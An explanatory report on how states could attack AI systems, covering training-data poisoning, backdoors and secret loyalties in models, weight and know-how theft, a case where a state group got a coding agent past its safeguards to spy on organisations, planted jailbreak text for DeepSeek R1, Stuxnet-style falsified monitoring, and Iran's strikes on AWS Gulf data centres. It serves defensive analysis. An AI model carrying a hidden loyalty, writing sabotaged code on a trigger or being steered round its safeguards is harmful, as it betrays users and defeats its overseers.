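# State sabotage of AI systems and the role of national-security expertise in countering it

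## How a government could attack an AI system

A government can attack another country's AI systems by stealing a finished model, corrupting its training data, tampering with its hardware, or destroying the data centers where it runs. The attacker, called a state actor, is either a government agency or a group working on a government's behalf. The target is usually a private company, since private companies build most of the leading models. Some of these attacks are publicly documented, while others have only been demonstrated in laboratories or forecast.

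### The parts of an AI system

A government could attack a language model by tampering with its training data. Pre-training, the first stage, uses very large bodies of text and code, much of which developers scrape from the public internet. An attacker can target this data without a break-in by publishing a web page and hoping that a developer collects it, but cannot tell whether the page will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), call this a "spray and pray" operation. Post-training, the later stage, uses smaller and more carefully chosen data to shape how the model behaves. Most of this data comes from private sources, so tampering with it generally takes inside access, but someone who has that access can study the filters and write material to pass them. If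 a developer trains on users' ratings, outsiders could also tamper with post-training by working as a group to coax bad answers out of the model and then reward them with a thumbs-up.

The next target is the training code, along with the know-how of the people who write it. Better methods alone halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND. Such know-how is worth stealing, and some of it is brief enough to pass on in a conversation. An intruder could also insert bugs or inefficiencies that slow the developer's work. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk to security researchers, Lahav and Nevo described machine-learning software as less secure than ordinary software. Their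 example was a flaw in Meta's Llama software that let attackers run malicious code on the server holding the model.

An AI system's code runs on specialised chips, often thousands of them at once. An attacker could alter a chip during manufacture or shipping. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought minor attackers would find this much harder than tampering with software, because it takes physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a long presence on the ground. A state can arrange all of these.

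A training run is the computation, which may last weeks or months, that produces a model's weights. These are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to generate some 750 words with a trained model. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, and can also remove many of its safeguards. Crudely altering weights is a less promising attack than copying them, because developers save snapshots during training and record how well each one performs, so random damage shows up as a sudden drop in performance. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real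 one. They propose using a checksum, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone changes the contents.

The chips in a data centre need so much electricity and cooling that both are targets. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) put the draw of a single AI rack at 30 to 100 kilowatts, with some reaching 250, and say that racks above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. An attacker can therefore stop the computers without reaching them, by cutting the power or the water. Because training runs save snapshots, a short outage may set one back by little more than the work done since the last snapshot. Wrecking the building would do more lasting damage, and Iran's drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

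Weaknesses in a developer's internal security are harder for outsiders to judge. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relayed a former OpenAI researcher's account of two exploitable flaws at the company. OpenAI allegedly left one unfixed for months after someone raised it on an internal channel. The company replied that the claims were unclear and appeared outdated. The version of the report that TIME saw omitted the technical details, so the public cannot determine whether the account is accurate.

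A government could also attack an AI system through the people who work on it. An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, whether recruited, coerced or acting alone. RAND asked twenty specialists about the possible routes of attack, and those who attended its workshop consistently ranked human intelligence work as the gravest threat. This includes bribery, extortion, seduction, placing an agent on the staff, and getting an employee to talk at a conference. *Who Governs the Machine* (2026) cites North Korean IT workers who used false identities to obtain legitimate access to companies. The FBI and the US Justice Department have documented these operations, which show that the method works against businesses but not that any such worker has reached the core of an AI laboratory.

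Finally, a government could attack the deployed service, which customers use to access the model over the internet. Silk Typhoon, a foreign intelligence operation under way since 2024, has targeted the keys that give programs access to such services. A rival can also train its own model on the service's answers, a technique known as distillation. Or an attacker can use the service for its own purposes. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts a case that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made public in November 2025. A state-backed group had tricked the company's coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations, with people intervening at only a few points. The group's targets were those organisations, but it had to get round the agent's safeguards first, and to that extent it attacked the AI system too.

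### What an attack damages

Security specialists classify attacks by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that a system's secrets stay secret, and a spy who copies a model's weights violates it. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system, and someone who trains hidden misbehaviour into a model violates it. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and an attacker can disrupt it by flooding a data centre with bogus traffic until it stops responding.

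Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is neglected compared with availability and confidentiality. Outages cost companies revenue, so they already have a strong reason to prevent them. Theft has at least been studied systematically. Two RAND reports list 38 ways to steal a model's weights and 44 ways to steal a developer's know-how, ranging from exploiting badly configured software to armed break-ins and military takeover. Nobody has drawn up a comparable framework for tampering. The point about integrity seems right. The argument about availability holds for ordinary failures but much less well for missile strikes, which no company would plan for just to protect its revenue.

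Attacks on integrity take two forms. Model sabotage is tampering that makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while model subversion makes it serve the attacker's ends. Sabotage is easier to notice because a developer that tests its model regularly will see the scores fall, whereas a subverted model may score as well as before.

The main method for either is data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound code for everyone except a customer whose files contain a certain phrase. Another possible result is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance someone's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. Forethought's *A Research Agenda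 for Secret Loyalties* describes the difference as one of degree, on two scales. The first is what activates the behaviour, ranging from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to the model's own continuous assessment of its circumstances. The second is what the model then does, ranging from one fixed action to whatever action it judges useful.

Researchers disagree about whether secret loyalties exist yet, partly because they define the term differently. Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty "sophisticated" only if the model schemes on the attacker's behalf, and they think current models lack the intelligence and awareness to do this. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* counts any model whose outputs advance an undisclosed party's interests. It reports that proof-of-concept versions can already be inserted into openly available models and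 escape audits that examine only behaviour, which does not contradict Banerjee and Aarne's narrower claim.

### What sets a state apart

Criminals attack computer systems every day, so it is fair to ask what a government adds. The plainest answer is scale. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes, on which it also built its scale of security levels for AI developers:

| Operation | People | Time | Budget, up to |
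|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| Standard operation by a leading state institution | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

These are rough definitions rather than measurements, and even the strongest states rarely mount operations of the last kind. The table also leaves out what a state has already built up, such as zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed. A criminal may have to buy or find one for the job, but a state with an established cyber service keeps a stock and can use the same one many times, so a further attack costs it far less than the price of a zero-day would suggest.

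States can also use the law. China requires anyone with a presence in the country to report newly found zero-days to the government, which, according to Lahav and Nevo, passes them to its own hackers. RAND adds that a developer will find it much harder to protect its weights if it is based in a country whose intelligence services regularly act against domestic organisations. Such services can pressure a company in ways that foreign spies cannot.

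Governments may know techniques that nobody else does. Lahav and Nevo give the example of reading a computer's contents from the electromagnetic radiation it emits. Van Eck published the method in 1985, but several governments had been using it since the Second World War. This history doesn't establish what any government can do today, but many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that claim. If it is even roughly correct, a count of known attacks is too low, though that is not evidence of any particular secret attack.

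Criminals also have less reason to tamper with a model. Ransomware and stolen data bring in money directly, whereas criminals could profit from a poisoned model only indirectly, if at all, for example by skewing its investment advice and trading before users act on it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore leave criminal gangs off their list of likely attackers and rank states first.

States have their own reasons to hold back. The first is attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack. A government that is caught faces diplomatic damage and possible sanctions and retaliation. The second is that using a zero-day risks revealing it. Once the victim repairs the flaw, the tool is worth little, so a state may be unwilling to use one on a minor target. Reusing the tool costs almost nothing only as long as nobody notices it.

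The risk of being identified deters some kinds of attack more than others, and it should deter least those that are hardest to detect. Unlike a missile, which has a launch site, poisoned text on a public website may have no identifiable author. The victim may not realise that there was an attack, since CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a model an adversary has compromised may behave much like one whose training went wrong by itself.

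### Motives, and how likely sabotage is

A government might attack a rival's AI for any of four reasons, and they call for different methods.

A government may want to steal a model's weights, which give it a working model at once. It may also want to steal know-how, which can improve every model it trains afterwards if it has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

A government may attack an AI system to slow a rival down. Clancy and Naugle model AI competition as a contest over inputs, in which each side tries to enlarge its own supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers and to degrade the other's. For instance, a foreign information campaign could amplify local opposition to a new data centre or to the power line that would serve it. The model, which they call preliminary, is qualitative, so it identifies where a state could apply pressure but does not estimate how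 much any measure would achieve. Slowing a rival is also the motive behind a proposed deterrence regime in which a state that bids for AI dominance expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

A government may want to control what a rival's AI does. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence in 2028 poisoning an American coding agent so that it writes subtle security flaws whenever it detects an American software project. In their scenario, a handful of coding agents write most new code by then, so one successful operation gives access to thousands of systems that previously had to be broken into one at a time. This hypothetical attack depends on the poison getting past the filters and going unnoticed through nine months of use.

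A government may also want to disable an AI system in war, either by striking the data centre or by subtler means. For example, a drone with a backdoor could pass every test and then fail to fire on vehicles carrying a certain mark.

Banerjee and Aarne agree with sceptics that, at the AI capability levels of the time, states were unlikely to invest heavily in sabotage in the narrow sense of degrading a rival's models. They reason that the United States and China were not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and that AI was not yet instrumental to developing weapons. States have historically kept sabotage for military programmes and critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, malicious software aimed at industrial control systems. They expect the position to change because they think AI could soon become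 central to weapons and their design, and as strategically important as infrastructure already is. They argue that the historical pattern would then predict attacks on AI as well.

The argument is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation from a few precedents in other fields, and its conclusion depends on when the conditions come about. Iran's strikes suggest that a state may already regard data centres as worth attacking physically. There is less evidence for covert tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe only one attack on a model's integrity outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, planted text in public code repositories that gave users a way past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

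## Stuxnet: covert sabotage of a technical programme

Writers on AI sabotage have few cases to draw on, so they often turn to Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz from 2007 until its discovery in 2010. The United States and Israel created it to slow Iran's nuclear programme, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article in the cybersecurity publication Zero Day. This account of how it worked mostly follows Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), which combines an analysis of the code with information about the plant, some of it from official photographs of its control room.

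### How Stuxnet worked

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an obsolete design whose rotors often broke. Iran could tolerate this because it built centrifuges faster than they failed, and because a protection system closed the valves around a failing machine while the rest kept running. Its engineers were used to breakages, so damage from sabotage could easily be mistaken for ordinary failure.

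The control systems at Natanz were air-gapped, with no connection to the internet, so the attackers got in through people who had a reason to be there. Zero Day reports that a Dutch mole secretly installed Stuxnet in the autumn of 2007. Langner places more emphasis on contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and unknowingly carried in infected laptops and USB sticks. A 2009 version could also copy itself between computers on a trusted network, and Langner infers from this that the attackers may have lost their direct way in. Contractors then took it to their other clients, and it eventually reached roughly 100,000 computers worldwide.

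The 2007 version attacked the protection system, closing valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges and strained the rotors. It also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to both the operators and the automatic alarms during the attack. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says that this version targeted six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one section of the plant. The institute, a research group founded by the physicist David Albright, thought this could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious.

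The 2009 version changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. It ran them about a third too fast for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, taking the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. The attack suspended the normal control program, so any display that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last speed before the attack. The speed was normally constant, so a frozen figure looked right. Many accounts say that Stuxnet also played recorded readings to the operators during this attack, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. This version was cruder, and Langner thinks staff could have heard the rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

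Langner argues that the attackers deliberately limited the damage. The valve attack monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped short of wrecking them all at once, and the speed attack left the protection system working. Mass destruction would have been easier for Iran to investigate and might not have delayed the programme much longer, since in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. A steady run of unexplained breakages would destroy machines and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. The code is good evidence of what the attackers built, but Langner is inferring their aims.

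### How much damage it did

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that monitors nuclear programmes, counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009, the highest number up to then. By February 2010 Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of use, according to an analysis by Albright's institute reported in The Christian Science Monitor. The institute attributed the loss to Stuxnet, but it also estimated, in a report quoted by the Iran Times, that routine operation had broken about 1,000 more. It is hard to measure an attack's damage from outside when ordinary losses are about as large. Langner points out that nobody had published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had another cause.

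Estimates of the delay differ more. Langner put the setback at two years. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. The institute (2011) also tracked how much enriched uranium the plant produced from each unit of gas fed into it. This ratio rose after the attack, and by the autumn of 2011 it was back at roughly its level of summer 2009. The ratio measures efficiency, not total output, but it gives no sign of lasting harm to the surviving centrifuges.

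The best argument for a larger effect is that Iran may have had limited materials for making centrifuges. The institute thought Iran might have been able to build only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in all. With 9,000 deployed and about 2,000 broken, Iran had already used up about 11,000, so each loss mattered more than the size of the plant would suggest. Even so, the evidence supports a modest delay better than a two-year one.

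Jon Lindsay, a researcher at the University of California, argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that Stuxnet is evidence against the common view that cyberattacks favour weak states over strong ones and are becoming easier to carry out. His reasoning was that an attack this complex is difficult to build and gives a strong state only a marginal extra advantage over a weak one. Langner agrees that Stuxnet took the resources of a state, and thinks its makers must have tested it on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. Unlike Lindsay, he expects later attackers to reuse the techniques against ordinary power stations and chemical plants, which are easier to reach and run on similar equipment from a handful of suppliers.

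### fast16 and the corruption of calculations

Stuxnet broke physical machines, so it is an imperfect precedent for sabotaging a training run, which is a computation. A closer precedent came to light in April 2026. *fast16* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, describes malware from 2005 that altered the results of engineering calculations by changing the calculation software as the computer loaded it. The malware also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would probably get the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS notes that checking the result on a completely separate system would have defeated the attack.

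SentinelLABS could not identify every program that fast16 was meant to alter. Its best matches were three packages used for work such as crash testing, structural analysis and modelling water. Symantec's later analysis, *Fast16*, confirmed one of the three, LS-DYNA, and added a similar program called AUTODYN. Symantec found that the malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives. It concluded that these simulations were of uranium being compressed in a nuclear weapon, based on the conditions the malware checked for. According to Zero Day, the false figures showed too little pressure in the uranium core, so engineers could have concluded that a sound design had failed.

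Albright told Zero Day that the likely effect was wasted time and lower morale, as the team tried to fix a problem that did not exist. SentinelLABS had suggested that corrupted calculations might degrade real equipment or even contribute to a catastrophe. Albright doubts that the bad numbers led to either outcome, because he expects the engineers would have noticed poor results first.

Symantec found indirect signs that the engineers noticed the strange results. The malware contained separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. One explanation is that the engineers blamed the new version for the results and went back to the old one, and that the attackers then added support for it. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal and says the engineers' reaction remains unclear.

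Researchers therefore know much more about what fast16 did to calculations than about what it achieved. Two companies analysed the code, though not entirely independently, since SentinelLABS thanks the threat-hunting team at Broadcom, Symantec's owner, for early help. SentinelLABS also published identifying details that let other researchers look for the same files. Albright thinks Iran was the target but cannot exclude North Korea or Syria. The main clue to fast16's origin is a leaked list in which the US National Security Agency told its hackers to ignore fast16 if they came across it, which suggests that the agency or an ally made it. The Chinese security company Antiy disputes how SentinelOne presented the discovery, and its reply, *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, treats the disclosure as a display of power.

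SentinelLABS dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet. Zero Day disputes this because the people behind Stuxnet were already registering internet domains for it in November 2005. It suggests that the two may have belonged to one campaign. Either way, fast16 stayed out of public view for many years. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, in 2017, and by 2026 only one of the site's scanners flagged it, with limited confidence. This single case lends some support to the claim by RAND's interviewees that most major state operations never become public.

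### Comparison with a training run

Stuxnet and fast16 are evidence that states have built covert tools to spoil technical work and disguise the cause. Nobody has publicly documented a state degrading an AI training run, so the claim that the same approach would work on an AI developer is an inference. Proposals to deter a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage depend on that inference.

Crude damage to a training run should be easier to notice than damage at Natanz. In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training loss measures how wrong its predictions are. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, and developers average this over many tokens. If *p* were always one quarter, the loss would be about 1.39, and if it were always one half, the loss would be about 0.69.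 Developers plot the loss during training. It normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so they can see from a sudden rise that something has gone wrong.

Developers can then resume training from the last sound snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, whereas Iran could not restore a broken rotor. But a checkpoint restores only the weights, so a fault in the training code, the data or the chips will make the resumed run go wrong in the same way. An intruder who controlled the monitoring software could also falsify the loss curve, much as Stuxnet's valve attack falsified the sensor readings. This would be hard to keep up, because developers also test their checkpoints on separate tasks.

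A small fault that made every training step slightly less effective would be harder to catch. The loss would still fall smoothly, but would end up higher than it should. To notice this, a developer has to know what the final loss should have been, and usually estimates it by training smaller models and extrapolating. If the same fault had affected the smaller models, the forecast could be wrong in the same direction and the final model might look normal. An engineer who checked fast16's output on another infected computer would have the same problem.

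The defence that SentinelLABS describes would also help here. A developer could repeat a short stretch of training from a checkpoint on separate computers with independently installed software, then compare the results. This would take far less computing than repeating the whole run. The results may differ even without tampering, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The developer would have to decide how large a difference is suspicious, and a fault that caused a smaller difference could go undetected. The test would also miss a fault in the training data if both computers used the same data.

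Even small losses could be worth an attacker's trouble. If training methods keep improving at the pace RAND reported, sabotage that doubled the computation a developer needed would cancel about eight months of progress, and sabotage that increased it by a tenth would cancel about one month. These estimates assume that the developer doesn't buy more chips to compensate.

The strongest part of the analogy is that Stuxnet and fast16 could both pass for ordinary failure. IR-1 rotors also broke without sabotage, and an engineer whose simulated bomb fails will first suspect the design. AI training runs can likewise disappoint for innocent reasons, such as a bug or a poor mix of data. AI developers have the advantage of knowing about Stuxnet. A Symantec researcher told Zero Day that in 2005 people still mostly trusted their computers, so fast16's victims would probably not have suspected sabotage.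 But suspicion can also do harm. Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment after Stuxnet was discovered, and a developer that investigated every disappointing model as possible sabotage would lose time even if nobody had attacked it.

The analogy is weakest as a guide to how hard an attack would be. The makers of Stuxnet and fast16 tailored them to particular equipment and software. Langner notes that Iran later changed the layout of its cascades, which would have made the valve attack useless. AI developers revise their training code far more often than Iran rebuilt its cascades, so tampering designed for one version might have no effect on the next, or might crash it and be discovered. But much of the software that developers use is public, and an attacker could rehearse on rented chips, which are much easier to obtain than a working uranium cascade. The attacker would probably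 still need continuing access to the developer's systems, or a source on its staff, to keep up with private changes.

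## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf

Iran attacked Amazon's data centres openly, unlike the makers of Stuxnet and fast16, who hid what they had done. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day Iran launched drones at the Gulf states, and some of the drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division of Amazon that rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. Another drone strike near an AWS site in Bahrain damaged that site too.

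### Damage and repair

Amazon gave few details at first. It reported that objects had struck a UAE data centre and started a fire, and emergency crews switched off the site's power and generators, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility*. Amazon confirmed that drones were the cause nearly 36 hours after its first notice of disruption, according to the technology news site The Stack. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

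Amazon repeatedly lengthened its estimate of how long recovery in Bahrain would take. Its early status-page notices, copied in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, described a localised power problem that would take many hours to fix. In later notices, Amazon estimated at least a day. By 30 April it expected recovery to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from the database company MongoDB to its customers. On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore anything customers had stored only in Bahrain.

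The strikes defeated the main protection that AWS offers its customers. AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that if one zone fails, the others can take over. All the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, which lets them exchange data quickly, as AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains. That distance should keep a fire or a flood from reaching two zones, but an attacker with many drones can hit more than one. In the UAE, the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones. The third kept working normally at first, apart from some services that depended on the other two, but by September Amazon listed it as affected too.

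AWS's Bahrain region lost one availability zone in March and a second in April, after which the whole region became unavailable. Alkira, a company that uses AWS, reported trouble in a second Bahrain zone on 24 March, so the problems there may have begun before the date Amazon gives. The Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked an AWS building in Bahrain, and the country's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after what the authorities called an Iranian attack. Amazon had been urging customers to move since March, so most had left by the time the region failed.

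Banking apps, financial technology platforms and corporate services in the region stopped working, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report from September. Little is publicly known about which banks the outage affected or for how long. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* cites one source for the banking disruption, an unnamed person familiar with the situation. The outage stayed local, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had disrupted services around the world.

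Six months after the strikes, more than 130 computing services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each. In one of the three UAE zones, it could not recover data that customers had stored nowhere else, and it was still working on the other two zones. Amazon said it was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. In mid-November, Sentivel still listed a major outage in both regions.

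### Iran's reasons and its later threats

The Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA en cas de reprise* (2026), Iran argues more broadly that data centres in the region are not purely civilian because they host cloud services for American forces and intelligence agencies. *Tehran raises stakes with data centre threat*, published by the Dubai-based Gulf News, describes such targets as civilian technology infrastructure.

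Press reports of the strikes do not establish whether the damaged buildings were used for military work, and Amazon declined to answer The Stack's questions. Amazon could support the US military without running military work at these sites. The Guard's stated reason concerned the company, so it would apply equally to an Amazon building that served only local shops and banks. Justifying a strike by how a building was used would require evidence about that building.

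Iran soon extended its threats to other firms. In late March the Guard published a list of 18 companies it might target, including the Emirati AI company G42, according to EnterpriseAM, a Middle East business publication. The list included suppliers of general-purpose computing, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia, alongside the arms manufacturer Boeing and the military software company Palantir.

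A military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, then threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities if the United States damaged Iran's power infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reported that his video singled out Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, and showed satellite images of it. Iran did not carry out this threat.

Iran resumed its threats in October, when Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, warned that it could attack undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities if the United States and Israel renewed their offensive. Less than a week later, the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority". He told governments, funds and companies in the region not to give finance, equity, land or energy to AI or data firms that aided invasions, and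 added, "Assist them and face our enforcement." Europa Press' *Irán advierte a los países de la región contra "dar recursos* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the authority would do.

At the end of November Rezaei told CNN that Iran could strike American data centres under construction in the region and cause an economic crisis worse than the one in 1929. He named no site and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

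Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reported that about half a dozen analysts consulted by CNN rejected the economic prediction. They thought sustained attacks could seriously harm Gulf economies, which have about 115 data centres between them, but would not paralyse global networks or bring down the American economy. Gulf News adds that the International Energy Agency expects the United States to account for about half of the world's data centre market by 2030. The narrower threat to sites in the Gulf is much more credible, since Iran has already hit some.

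Gulf News interprets Rezaei's warning as an attempt to deter Washington from going back to war. If that is right, Iran is threatening data centres to gain leverage over Washington, not to slow down American AI. Proposals to deter a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage depend on a state being willing to attack in order to slow that project down, and the Gulf strikes are weak evidence that any state would.

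### What the strikes show about AI

Iran's strikes show that a state at war will attack an American technology company's data centres, and that such an attack can put them out of use for more than half a year. The targets were cloud facilities rather than clusters training frontier models (the most capable models of the day), so the strikes do not show that a state has interrupted the development of a leading AI system.

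Some of Amazon's experience should apply to AI developers. Customers who kept copies of their data in another region could restart there, while those who had stored everything in Bahrain lost it. A developer that stores copies of its weights and checkpoints at a distant site would still have its model after a strike.

Replacing the computers would be harder. A company that runs a banking app needs a modest number of ordinary machines, which other AWS regions can supply. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips with very fast connections between them, so its owner would have to find a similar cluster with spare capacity. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions is an AWS partner, told Haranas that capacity for running AI models was scarce. A strike on a training cluster would therefore probably destroy less irreplaceable data than the Gulf strikes did but delay its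 owner longer. This is an inference that nobody has publicly tested.

### Why large AI sites are easier to find and disable

Clancy and Naugle, who work at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, give estimates for eleven large AI sites in the United States and China. They took the processor and power figures from Epoch AI, a research group that compiled them from open sources. This suggests that such sites are hard to conceal, since a foreign intelligence service can read the same sources and also has satellites and spies. Five of the sites are listed below, with rounded figures.

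| Site | Processors (as Nvidia H100s) | Direct power (megawatts) | Total power (megawatts) | Cooling water (litres per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon Project Rainier, Indiana | 472,000 | 751 | 856 | 458,000 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 476,000 | 614 | 700 | 375,000 |
| xAI Colossus 1, Tennessee | 276,000 | 498 | 568 | 304,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 168,000 | 474 | 540 | 289,000 |
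| OpenAI-Oracle Stargate, Texas | 255,000 | 295 | 336 | 180,000 |

The first column converts each site's chips into the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. The last two columns are multiples of the power that each site's computers draw. Clancy and Naugle assume that a specialised AI data centre draws 1.14 megawatts for every megawatt that reaches its computers, with the extra 0.14 going to cooling and other losses. Project Rainier's computers draw 751 megawatts, so the whole site draws about 856 megawatts (751 × 1.14). Clancy and Naugle also assume that cooling takes 0.61 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. Rainier's computers use 751,000 kilowatt-hours in an hour, so cooling them for that hour takes about 458,000 litres.

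The water figures are averages applied to every site, so actual use at any one site could be quite different. The processor and power figures are a snapshot, and the sites change quickly.

A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs large power lines and cooling equipment, and its owner cannot move it. It also concentrates much computing in one place. Two of the eleven sites, Project Rainier and Prometheus, hold almost a third of the processors at all eleven. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* concludes that an adversary can "locate, measure, and degrade" a country's AI capability.

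An attacker may be able to hold back a country's computing without hitting the chips. In Clancy and Naugle's model, rising demand for computing exposes a shortage of some input, such as electricity, and the shortage prompts investment that adds capacity only after a delay. Even a country with plenty of chips can't keep expanding its computing if it lacks the power or water to run them. If this is right, an attacker should choose whichever input the victim would take longest to replace. A missile could destroy that input, but Help Net Security points out that hacking a site's power and cooling controls would leave less evidence of who was responsible.

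One advantage of a large campus over a small data centre is that destroying all of it would take many more hits. A drone that wrecks a small data centre might destroy only one hall of the campus, and the other halls could keep working if they did not share the damaged power or cooling equipment.

A data centre that is easy to find may still be hard to reach. The Emirati sites are within about 200 miles of Iran, close enough for cheap drones. Iran cannot send a cheap drone to a site in Indiana, although foreign agents could still attack it.

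### Protecting a data centre from attack

AWS guards its sites with fences, security staff, cameras and alarms, which AP notes were designed to keep out intruders, not to stop missiles. The Gulf states and their partners have therefore been considering other defences.

Air defence is the most direct way to protect data centres. Security analysts told EnterpriseAM that operators' cheaper options are to install nets that catch drones or to jam the signals that guide them. Systems that shoot down incoming weapons, such as Israel's Iron Dome, are more expensive.

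Some drones would get through even if these defences rarely failed. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war. If defences had stopped 95 per cent of them, more than 140 would still have landed. Interceptions can also cause damage. Clancy and Naugle say that debris from a downed drone caused the first damage in Bahrain, though Amazon attributes that damage to a nearby strike.

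Building underground or with blast-resistant materials would protect the chips better, and Emirati officials have considered both, but a buried building's power lines would still be unprotected. Either measure would also add to the cost of data centres that are already expensive. The Hindustan Times reprint puts the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity, while Clancy and Naugle's figures for Project Rainier work out at about $32 billion. G42 and the Saudi company Humain have announced plans to harden their sites but have given no details, so outsiders cannot judge what the extra protection will cost.

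The UAE is considering spreading its computers across a national network of data centres instead of concentrating them on the campus it had planned in Abu Dhabi, which would cover 26 square kilometres and draw 5 gigawatts. The plan is not final and is not expected to change Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase. Dispersal would limit the damage from any one strike, but AWS lost its Gulf regions even though it had spread them over several zones. The UAE is also small and close to Iran, so an attacker could still reach many of the new sites.

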